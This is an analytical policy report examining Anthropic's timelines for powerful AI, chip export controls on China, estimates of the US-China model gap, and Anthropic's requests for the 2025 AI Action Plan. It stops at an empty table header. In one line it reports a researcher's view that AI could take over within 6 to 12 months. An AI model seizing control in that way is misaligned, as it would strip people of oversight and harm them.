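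Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, a level reached five months earlier than in the 2027 scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a standard at least as demanding as Anthropic's definition of powerful AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

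Several of the simpler methods, which extend recent trends in different ways, put the arrival of the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These results support Anthropic's dates less than they seem to, because the biggest reason for the new forecast was METR's assessment, which relied on evidence from inside Anthropic.

Opinion elsewhere remains divided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many skeptics.

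### What if the date slips?

If powerful AI arrived three years late, in about 2030 or 2031, Anthropic's case would lose much of its urgency. Even a slow Congress could hold hearings, see how the state laws work and still act in time. The democratic lead would also have to last longer, because a 12-to-24-month lead in 2028 would not settle who gets powerful AI first in 2031. Governments would have to keep up the controls and close new loopholes until then.

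A delay of ten years would do more damage. Today's chips would be obsolete by then, and export controls would help only if they held back China's own chip industry for a decade. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's total output of computing power is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, but those figures are weak evidence about 2037. Meanwhile the United States would face the drawbacks of the controls, such as lost sales and friction with allies, every year. Building power plants at emergency speed would also have been a mistake, although the plants might still be useful.

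The reason for a delay would matter as much as its length. If more computing power stopped producing better models, an advantage in chips would matter less. If AI were little help in AI research, the leader couldn't use it to pull far ahead, and rivals could catch up. But if companies had deliberately slowed down, the case for export controls might become stronger, because a rival that did not slow down could overtake them.

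Some of Anthropic's requests do not depend on when powerful AI arrives. Mythos Preview can already find serious software flaws, so governments have reason to test models and protect them from theft even if powerful AI never arrives.

An early arrival would also make the strategy harder to carry out. In June 2026 Amodei worried that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. If powerful AI comes in 2027, new chip controls may have little time to affect who builds it. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the training recipe for an automated researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model weights.

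## Would denying China chips secure a lead?

The United States has a very large lead over China in chips but only a modest one in models. It has about three times as many AI chips by one count, and its chips are much better. On broad measures of capability, the best Chinese models have mostly stayed four to eight months behind. Anthropic thinks the lead in models could grow to one or two years if governments closed the loopholes in the export controls. A simple calculation shows how this could happen, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

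### The argument of January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones and seemed to have cost very little. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls on chips to China now mattered even more, although there seemed to be little point in them if good models needed so few chips.

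He began with scaling laws. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. He thinks spending ten times as much may raise a model's skill from an undergraduate's level to a PhD's.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power, which Amodei calls "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of 2, a model that would have cost $10 million to train costs $5 million. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms made training about 1.68 times cheaper each year. In 2025 he guessed that the figure was about 4, counting better hardware as well. He did not expect demand for chips to fall, because smarter models are so valuable that companies spend all the savings on training them. Investment since then fits his view. Kyle Chan told a House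 committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion that year.

Sometimes developers find a new kind of training to scale up. Until 2023 they mostly trained models on more and more internet text. In 2024 they began to add a stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason through a problem before it answers. Everyone was still spending little on this stage, so going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei thought this explained how DeepSeek made R1. The company already had a strong base model, V3, and could turn it into a good reasoning model with little money. Several companies could do the same at the time, but he expected that to end soon, as the leading companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

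Better methods would therefore not remove the need for chips. Amodei still expected powerful AI to require millions of chips, and he asked whether China would be able to get them.

### Unipolar and bipolar worlds

Amodei was sure that several American companies would have millions of chips in 2026 or 2027. If China had them too, he expected a "bipolar world" in which both countries had powerful AI. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, making the world "unipolar" at least for a time. He did not expect Chinese-made chips to compete any time soon, and he thought a million chips would be hard to smuggle. He therefore saw well-enforced export controls as "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips.

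Amodei doubted that a bipolar world would stay balanced. He thought that even with equally good models, China could probably put more talent, money and attention into military uses, and that its large industrial base would help it pull ahead in everything else. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding replies that China is slow to put new technology to use. It has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding's research also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military industry. Amodei gives no comparable data. His view is most plausible for weapons that depend on factories, such as drones, and least plausible for software.

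Amodei thought a unipolar world might last because AI can help to build better AI. Anthropic explains in *2028* that researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Better algorithms then get more out of each chip, and the cycle speeds up once AI does the research. In a 2025 comment on export controls, Anthropic told the government that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage".

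An invented example shows the extent of this effect. Suppose the leader is one year ahead, and each side's training becomes 4 times more efficient every year. The leader's AI then begins to do research, which doubles the speed of progress, so the leader's efficiency now grows 16-fold a year. A year later, the leader's advantage in efficiency has grown from 4-fold to 16-fold, and the follower's AI reaches the same stage. From then on the follower also improves 16-fold a year, so it stays one year behind. The leader has a much bigger advantage in capability, but no extra time. Its lead in time would grow only if the follower progressed more slowly than the leader did at the same stage, which a shortage of chips could cause.

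### Was DeepSeek-V3 surprisingly cheap?

Much of the alarm about DeepSeek came from the claim that V3 cost about $6 million to train. Gregory Allen explained the figure in testimony to Congress. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), which at an estimated $2 each comes to $5.576 million. That covers only the final training run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek ran before it.

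Amodei worked out what V3 should have cost if nothing unusual had happened:

1. The American models closest to it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were up to a year older. In a year, the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about 4.
2. V3 was not as good as those models. Amodei put the difference at a factor of about 2 in training cost.
3. Since 4 × 2 = 8, a model like V3 should have cost about one-eighth as much as the American models.

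Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost that much, V3 was exactly on trend, and if Sonnet cost less, V3 cost more than the trend implied. He concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best.

Both factors are his own guesses. With a yearly factor of 3 and a quality factor of 1.5, V3 should have cost 4.5 times less than Sonnet, or about $10 million if Sonnet cost $45 million. DeepSeek would then have beaten the trend by a factor of nearly 2. That would be impressive, but far less so than people suggest when they compare DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies spend.

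Amodei credited DeepSeek with real engineering innovations, and he thought it significant that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected fall in cost. But he did not think it had succeeded with few chips. According to press reports that he could not confirm, DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was a third to a half as many chips as the major American AI companies had.

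### How long a lead would more chips give?

In *2028*, Anthropic writes that the United States could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector and a lead of 12 to 24 months. It gives no calculation connecting the two. The following sum only illustrates how they might be connected.

Suppose the follower has one-eleventh of the leader's compute. It can train a model as good as the leader's current one only when such a model has become 11 times cheaper. If costs fall by a factor of 4 each year, they fall by a factor of 4^t in t years. The delay is therefore the value of t for which 4^t = 11:

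t = log 11 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

This delay is about 21 months, which is within Anthropic's range. If costs fall by a factor of 10 each year, the delay is log 11 / log 10, or just over one year. Faster progress in efficiency therefore shortens the lead that an advantage in chips provides. This is awkward for Anthropic, because it expects AI to speed up that progress.

The sum leaves out several things:

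- **Growth in compute:** The follower also keeps adding chips. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reports that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. If both sides grow at that rate while costs fall by a factor of 4, the delay shrinks to log 11 / log 16.8, or about ten months. (This is slightly too short, because Amodei's factor of 4 already includes some better hardware.)
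- **Concentration:** One company or project trains a model, so the ratio between the two largest projects matters more than the ratio between countries. In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China has only 15% of the world's compute but puts 10% of the world total into a single national project. The largest American project has 15–20%. The ratio is then 1.5 to 2, and the original formula gives a delay of three and a half to six months.
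- **Access to ideas:** The sum assumes that both sides become more efficient at the same speed. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, the follower takes longer. If the follower copies the leader's models, it catches up sooner.
- **Running the models:** A follower that trains an equally good model still has far fewer chips to run it on, so it can put fewer copies to work.

Growth in compute alone brings the delay below 12 months. The lead Anthropic hopes for would require a ratio well above 11, or a follower whose chip supply grows more slowly than the leader's.

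### How many chips does China have?

Anthropic's figures for Huawei, 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, match those of McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He multiplied the number of chips each company was likely to make by the performance of each chip, which he took from the companies' published plans. For Nvidia, he assumed 6.75 million chips in 2026 and just over 10 million in 2027. The two percentages come from his most generous case for Huawei, in which it makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his middle case, Huawei makes half as many, and its computing power falls to 1% of Nvidia's by 2027. Anthropic therefore did not pick the figures most favorable to its argument.

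The share falls even as Huawei doubles its production, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. McGuire calculated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the lithography machines it would need to make denser chips.

In a later study, Epoch AI reached nearly the same result from newer data. It converted every chip into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million. Huawei's share is just under 4%, and at most 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

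Chinese firms bought more than 10 million units of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that with Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply it with in 2028, its output would reach only about 11%.

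The 11-fold advantage is harder to trace. Anthropic attributes it to "one study" and makes it conditional on tighter controls. Other estimates vary widely because they count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips and puts the totals for the end of 2025 at 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China, a threefold advantage that doesn't account for chip quality. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes foreign chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle, and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* covers only chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones, and puts their share at just over 5%. IFP, an American policy institute, looked only at compute produced in 2026 and estimated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times if China could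 neither import nor smuggle chips.

If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, the simple formula gives a lead of under ten months for a ratio of 3 and almost three years for a ratio of 49.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 range from about one month to eight months. The longest comes from CAISI, the US government's testing body. CAISI (2026) estimated each model's ability from its results on test tasks, much as a student's ability is estimated from exam questions. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI is not a neutral party, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of them were unpublished, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model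 to pass them.

Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed". Anthropic's top model led by 2.7% in March 2026, but this is a difference in scores and does not show how many months China would need to catch up.

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking, and cost 40% less. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), compared Kimi K3 with American models on two indexes. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was about five months behind, by a preliminary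 estimate, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which adjusts for the difficulty of each test. Kimi K3 was excellent at designing web pages, but it did worse in research-level mathematics than a seven-month-old American model.

Because a single release can be unusually good or bad, scaling01 also fitted trend lines to the best models from each country. The gap between the lines was about 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI.

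| Source | Date | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Best Chinese and American models, on the ECI |
| Business Today, on Stanford's index | March 2026 | 2.7% | Scores of the top models |
| DeepSeek's own tests, as CAISI read them | April 2026 | About 2 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests DeepSeek chose |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on unpublished tests |
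| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average | Open-weight and closed models, on the ECI |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | Kimi K3, on the ECI |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | 2.9 months | Trend lines for each country's best models, on the Artificial Analysis index |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | 6.1 months | Trend lines for each country's best models, on the ECI |

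The shorter gaps come mostly from popular tests of everyday work, and the longer ones from unpublished tests and indexes that adjust for difficulty. The shorter gaps matter more to a company choosing a chatbot, but the longer ones matter more to Anthropic's argument about military power, which is mainly about the hardest tasks a model can do.

All these estimates measure how long ago American companies had a model as good as China's best one today. Estimating how long China will need to reach today's American level is harder. scaling01 projected that the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories would match Claude Mythos Preview almost nine months after its release. The estimates also cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, so the gap between the models the laboratories had built may have been wider than the gap between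 those they sold.

### Has Amodei's prediction held up?

Amodei's prediction about chips has held up so far. He expected the gap between DeepSeek and the American companies to grow greatly with the next generation of data centers, and Epoch AI finds that the Chinese share of the world's compute has fallen.

His sharp division between two worlds has held up less well. ChinaTalk estimates that China already has computing power equivalent to millions of H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* implies that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had the equivalent of only about four million at the end of 2025. But China's chips are spread over many companies, and the number that a frontier project needs keeps rising. China's share of total computing power and how far it concentrates that share are therefore better tests of whether the world is bipolar than whether it has "millions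 of chips".

Amodei's prediction about models has mostly been wrong so far. He expected that several companies would be able to make good reasoning models only for a short time. Almost two years later, Chinese companies still release models only months behind the best American ones.

Anthropic says the gap is narrow because Chinese laboratories get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying American models. All of this happens, but the explanation makes it hard to disprove the theory that denying China chips secures a lead. Anthropic can say the controls work if the gap widens and need tightening if it stays narrow. A better test would be whether the gap grows after governments close a major loophole. Another possible reason for the narrow gap, suggested by scaling01, is that catching up is easier than going first because the leader has already shown what works.

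RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) defends the controls on different grounds. It predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and advised policymakers not to overreact. In RAND's view, total compute matters more than the gap between the best models, because a country with more chips can use AI far more widely in its economy. If that is right, chip controls could be worthwhile even if they never produce a 12-month lead.

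### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Ding warns that the controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips and a supply chain that future controls cannot reach. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese companies seemed to roll out their own chips faster as the controls tightened, and that these chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) expects Chinese products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year.

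Anthropic answers that China launched its big chip programs years before the controls, and that those programs have still not produced a competitive industry. The early start shows that China would have tried to build one even without the controls. But the controls also gave Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, which subsidies could not do. Epoch AI describes how those customers could help Huawei improve its software. The software is so much less mature than Nvidia's that DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. If more Chinese laboratories have to use the chips, they will find the faults, and Huawei can fix them.

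Manufacturing is a bigger obstacle. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But these processors are of limited use without fast memory, and Epoch AI expects a memory shortage to hold Huawei back for the next few years. After that, the main problem will be that each chip is less powerful. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of circuits, but not in its AI chips until 2030. Ding's objection is therefore weak if powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, but much stronger if it arrives in the mid-2030s.

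### Does scarcity make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

The German broadcaster DW (2026) reports that Chinese companies responded to the chip controls by concentrating on open models built on "good enough" technology. These models are often cheap to run. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

Amodei doubts that the controls caused DeepSeek to innovate. He credits its very good engineers, and thinks that in early 2025 it was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. He also expects American companies to adopt any efficient method they have not already found. If a new method doubles what both sides get from each chip, an 11-fold advantage is still 11-fold. The follower gains ground only if it keeps the method to itself, and DeepSeek has published many of its methods.

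Chinese executives complain about the scarcity of chips. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive said "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Executives would naturally like more chips, but they would have little reason to complain if the controls only made them more efficient.

### Would a lead last?

Amodei admitted in January 2025 that he did not know whether a unipolar world would last. Anthropic was more confident in *2028*, which described a chance to "lock in" a lead. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes this thinking in Washington, where many believed chip design, cloud computing and frontier research could secure lasting American dominance.

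Ding's main objection is that armies and economies take a long time to absorb a new technology. Electricity changed militaries over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI is similar, a lead of one or two years will end before it makes much difference. Anthropic expects armed forces to use a new model within weeks, and points to how quickly the two sides in Ukraine develop weapons. Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in the drones used there. His historical cases are good evidence about technologies that people had to install and learn to use, but weaker evidence about an AI that could do much of that work itself, which is the kind Anthropic expects.

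A change in American policy could also erase the lead in chips. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best chip it had allowed before. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own annual chip production could provide until 2028 or 2029. IFP estimated that unrestricted sales would cut the American advantage in new computing power from at least 21-fold to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold. In August 2026, however, TrendForce still thought it highly uncertain that H200s would reach China in large numbers.

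## What did Anthropic ask of the 2025 AI Action Plan, and what did it get?

The Action Plan of July 2025 partly met each of Anthropic's six requests. It adopted most of the general aims but few of the details, and left out a target for new power supply and a block on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The Trump administration already held many of these aims, so the overlap is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the plan. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about state AI laws from the start, and quarrelled publicly over them that autumn.

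### The submission

Anthropic sent a ten-page submission to OSTP on March 6, 2025. It asked the government to act on model testing, export controls and laboratory security in order to strengthen national security, both while companies were developing powerful AI and afterwards. It also made requests on energy, federal use of AI and economic monitoring, to make sure that Americans of all kinds shared in the prosperity AI brought.

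The language is nationalistic. Anthropic wrote of maintaining America's "dominance and leadership" in AI and of keeping the country "dominant over China and our other adversaries". It mentioned democratic values only once, in a warning about authoritarian countries that offer American AI companies cheap energy, and did not mention the coalition of democracies that Amodei had proposed five months earlier.

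The word "dominance" came from President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which called for the plan and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance". OpenAI (2025) quoted that sentence at the top of its submission but argued mostly for "democratic AI". Anthropic could therefore have made its usual case about democracies to the same readers, but chose not to.

### The requests and the plan

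The White House published the plan on July 23, and Anthropic responded the same day. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the plan's text in an online archive of AI policy.

| Request | What Anthropic asked for in March | What the plan recommends | Anthropic's response in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Keep the AI Safety Institute. Have NIST develop national security tests with developers and intelligence agencies. | CAISI, the renamed institute, tests frontier models for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks in partnership with developers. It also assesses foreign models. | Welcomed this and urged more investment in CAISI. Wanted more on transparency, such as public reports on safety tests. |
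| Export controls | Control the H20. Require agreements against smuggling. Let fewer chips go abroad without review. Control some model weights. Give BIS more money for enforcement. | Track chips through location features. Step up enforcement with intelligence agencies. Control more parts of chipmaking machines. The plan does not name the H20. | Agreed with the principle, but objected that the administration had just decided to allow H20 sales to China. |
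| Laboratory security | Share threat intelligence with laboratories. Speed up security clearances. Set new standards for AI data centers. | Help developers guard against hackers and insiders. Set standards for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use. | Praised "security coordination" in general terms. |
| Energy | Build 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Speed up permits and transmission lines. | Speed up permits. Open federal land to data centers and power plants. Improve the grid. The plan sets no target in gigawatts. | Applauded the faster permits. |
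| Federal adoption | Find every task in which federal staff process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. | Give AI tools and training to all federal employees whose work could benefit. | Called several of the proposals "closely aligned" with its own. |
| Economic monitoring | Add questions about AI to official surveys. Study how AI may change the tax base. | Study AI's effect on jobs, mainly with existing data. Set up a research hub at the Labor Department. Pay for retraining. | Welcomed the retraining and apprenticeships. |

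The plan leaned away from what Anthropic wanted on model weights. It encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, though it left the choice to each developer.

IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, points out that the plan also had no legal force. The White House released three binding executive orders with the plan, covering permits for data centers, exports of American AI technology, and what it called "woke AI" in the federal government. Only one of Anthropic's six requests, the one for faster permits, got its own order that day.

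### AI for every federal worker

The request on federal adoption was the broadest of the six. Anthropic asked the administration to find "every instance" across the government in which employees process text, images, audio or video, which covers nearly all desk work, and to add suitable AI systems. Anthropic wrote that this would in effect give every government worker an AI assistant.

Agencies would start with an inventory and some early trials, which would show them what stood in the way. Anthropic then proposed several steps:

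- **Money:** The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, would work with Congress to overcome shortages of funds and obstacles to purchasing. The budget itself would include substantial purchases of AI.
- **Rules:** Agencies would jointly find and remove regulations and procedures that slow down the use of AI, in both civilian and national security work.
- **Defense and intelligence:** The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would use all their existing powers to develop and buy AI faster. A joint working group would recommend changes to the government's purchasing rules while keeping "rigorous security and reliability standards".
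- **Public services:** Civilian agencies would pick the large programs in which AI could help the public most. Anthropic suggested tax processing, veterans' health care, paperwork delays at the health department and the backlog of Social Security cases.

Anthropic also wanted the White House to keep using the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, because it let agencies try out frontier models and build their ability to test them.

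This request would help Anthropic's business more directly than any of the others. The company sells AI assistants, and the same document listed government agencies among its customers. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology warned in its own submission that a hasty rollout could waste public money on "snake oil". The group wanted an independent body to oversee AI in national security. Anthropic asked for reliable products but not for outside oversight of how agencies used them.

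The plan went nearly as far as Anthropic wanted. It left out the government-wide inventory, but it recommended that the Defense Department list its priority workflows for automation. It also recommended that, once a workflow had been successfully automated, the department try to switch to the AI version permanently. This went further than Anthropic's request, which described AI that would "augment" the work of federal employees.

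### OpenAI and Google asked for different things

OpenAI and Google also wanted more electricity and faster government purchasing. The three companies differed most over rules for themselves.

OpenAI proposed that companies that worked with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis should not have to obey state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI complained that state legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google also asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic did not mention state AI laws in its submission. It wrote that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the government should require developers like itself to test for them.

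On chips, the companies disagreed about the Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 rule that sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy American AI chips freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other adversaries could buy none. Anthropic wanted stricter limits for the middle tier (Fortune, 2025). A buyer there could order up to 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would exploit this. OpenAI wanted to move many more countries into the top tier. Google thought the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Google sells cloud computing around the world and Anthropic does not, so each company's position suited its own business. The administration rescinded the rule in May, which made Anthropic's proposed changes moot.

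OpenAI and Google also asked the government to protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted work. Neither Anthropic's requests nor the plan covered copyright.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, studied all 10,068 public comments and read 45 of them closely. They found that the technology industry, with the notable exception of Anthropic, said very little about safety. They also counted Anthropic among the "national security hawks". Both descriptions fit, because Anthropic justified even its request for safety testing largely by the need to know what Chinese and other models could do.

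### Influence or agreement?

Anthropic wrote in July that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its submission. This could mean that the White House adopted Anthropic's ideas or just that the two agreed.

Anthropic had an opportunity to influence the plan. Dean Ball, the plan's main author, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that some public comments had been extremely useful, including specific ones about power for data centers. The comment period closed in mid-March, and the draft was about 75% similar to the final version by late April, so the comments arrived in time. But Ball did not credit Anthropic specifically, and he had done most of his research for the plan before he joined the White House.

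Other evidence suggests that the administration would have done much of this anyway. Anthropic praised Trump for making energy a priority from his first day and noted that the chip controls dated from his first term. IAPP compared the plan with comments from 755 organizations and found that the sections on energy and data centers matched what many of them had asked for. On export controls and military AI, the plan went further than the comments, so IAPP attributed those sections mainly to the administration's own priorities.

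Anthropic's influence on the plan would be easiest to detect in requests that few others made. Its most distinctive ideas, including the 50-gigawatt target, the new survey questions and the study of the tax base, are all missing from the plan. A possible sign of influence is the plan's proposal for an AI "Information Sharing and Analysis Center". Companies in critical industries already share information about threats through such centers, and Anthropic wanted AI laboratories and intelligence agencies to do something similar. However, the proposed center would serve critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, whereas Anthropic had wanted help for the laboratories.

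Drafts from before and after March 2025 would settle much of the question of whether Anthropic influenced the plan, especially if a passage appeared only after Anthropic had proposed it. Records of meetings would also help, since Ball said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan & 4 Months* that he had met hundreds of people while preparing the plan. Evidence that officials had intended to close the AI Safety Institute and changed their minds after companies objected would show that the companies had real influence. Anthropic would still have to share the credit, because the Center for Data Innovation, a policy institute, also asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute. On the public evidence, most of the overlap between Anthropic's proposals and the plan is explained by agreement rather than influence.

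### The dispute over state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed this in *The New York Times* in June. He argued that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze, and that a freeze without a federal law would leave the country with no protection at either level. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the measure.

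The Action Plan revived the idea in a weaker form. It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI-related funding, but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. In its response, Anthropic agreed that a patchwork of state laws would be a burden and said it would prefer a single national standard. But it would continue to oppose attempts to stop states from acting "if the federal government fails to act". Anthropic wanted much the same end result as OpenAI and Google, but disagreed with them about what should happen until Congress acted, which could take a long time.

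That September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on disclosing safety practices. In October David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fears of advanced AI. Sacks accused the company of using fear to achieve "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation for one's own benefit, and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

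Amodei replied a week later, pointing out that Anthropic had praised the Action Plan and had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department. He noted that SB 53 spared startups because it placed its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Many startups were Anthropic's customers, and he said harming them would make no sense.

The revenue threshold is a good answer to the complaint about startups. It doesn't show that Anthropic is free of self-interest, but Sacks was attacking the part of its program that it stood to gain least from. State transparency laws bring Anthropic no sales and give it little advantage over OpenAI and Google, which had also adopted voluntary safety frameworks.

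Anthropic also had critics who thought it was doing too little for regulation. Brakel (2025), in *The White House AI Action Plan*, criticized AI companies including Anthropic for lobbying in ways that contradicted their public statements on safety. He is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The tactics he described included focusing on minor issues and presenting regulation as surrender to China.

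The administration kept trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

Anthropic then took the dispute into the 2026 midterm elections. In February it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group led by two former congressmen, one Republican and one Democrat, that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The opposing campaign group, Leading the Future, wants a single, lighter national framework. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it had already raised about $125 million. Anthropic spent less, but its gift still makes Sacks's charge harder to dismiss, because the company was now paying to help elect the people who would regulate it.

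## Which chip export rules has Anthropic sought, and what became of them?

Anthropic has asked the US government to keep advanced chips out of China, stop smugglers, stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, and restrict sales of the machines that make chips. For most of 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration went against Anthropic on chip sales, letting Nvidia sell China first the H20 and then the far more powerful H200. In November 2026 the administration tightened its rules on rented chips, largely as Anthropic had wanted. By early December Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments to China, and Congress was preparing to ban sales of Nvidia's best chips there.

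### The four requests of March 2025

Nvidia introduced the H20 in 2024 for sale to China. American export rules limited a chip's processing power, so Nvidia gave the H20 less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but kept its memory large and fast. Anthropic asked the government to control the H20 too. It conceded that the chip was worse than the H100 for initial training, but said the chip excelled at generating text ("sampling").

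Generating text had become part of training through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. The model writes one word fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. The processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so fast memory can make up for a weak processor. A Chinese company could therefore use H20s to train its models to reason as well as to run them for customers.

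Anthropic also wanted the US government to make agreements with countries where smuggling to China was likely. Before such a country could host data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies, its government would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling, and stop local companies from working with the Chinese military. Foreign customs officers would help monitor chips that BIS cannot easily track from Washington, and their governments would have a reason to cooperate because they would want more chips.

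Anthropic also asked for a lower limit on orders that needed no review. Under the Diffusion Rule, buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 H100s this way. These orders did not count toward the rule's caps, so thirty front companies, each ordering slightly less than the limit, could collect about 50,000 chips. Anthropic did not name a new limit. It suggested that the four members of the End-User Review Committee, a government panel, should choose it, since a very low limit would also interfere with ordinary business.

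Finally, Anthropic asked for more money for BIS to enforce the controls, but gave no figure. It was still calling for bigger enforcement budgets in May 2026.

### How policy changed

| Date | Decision | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
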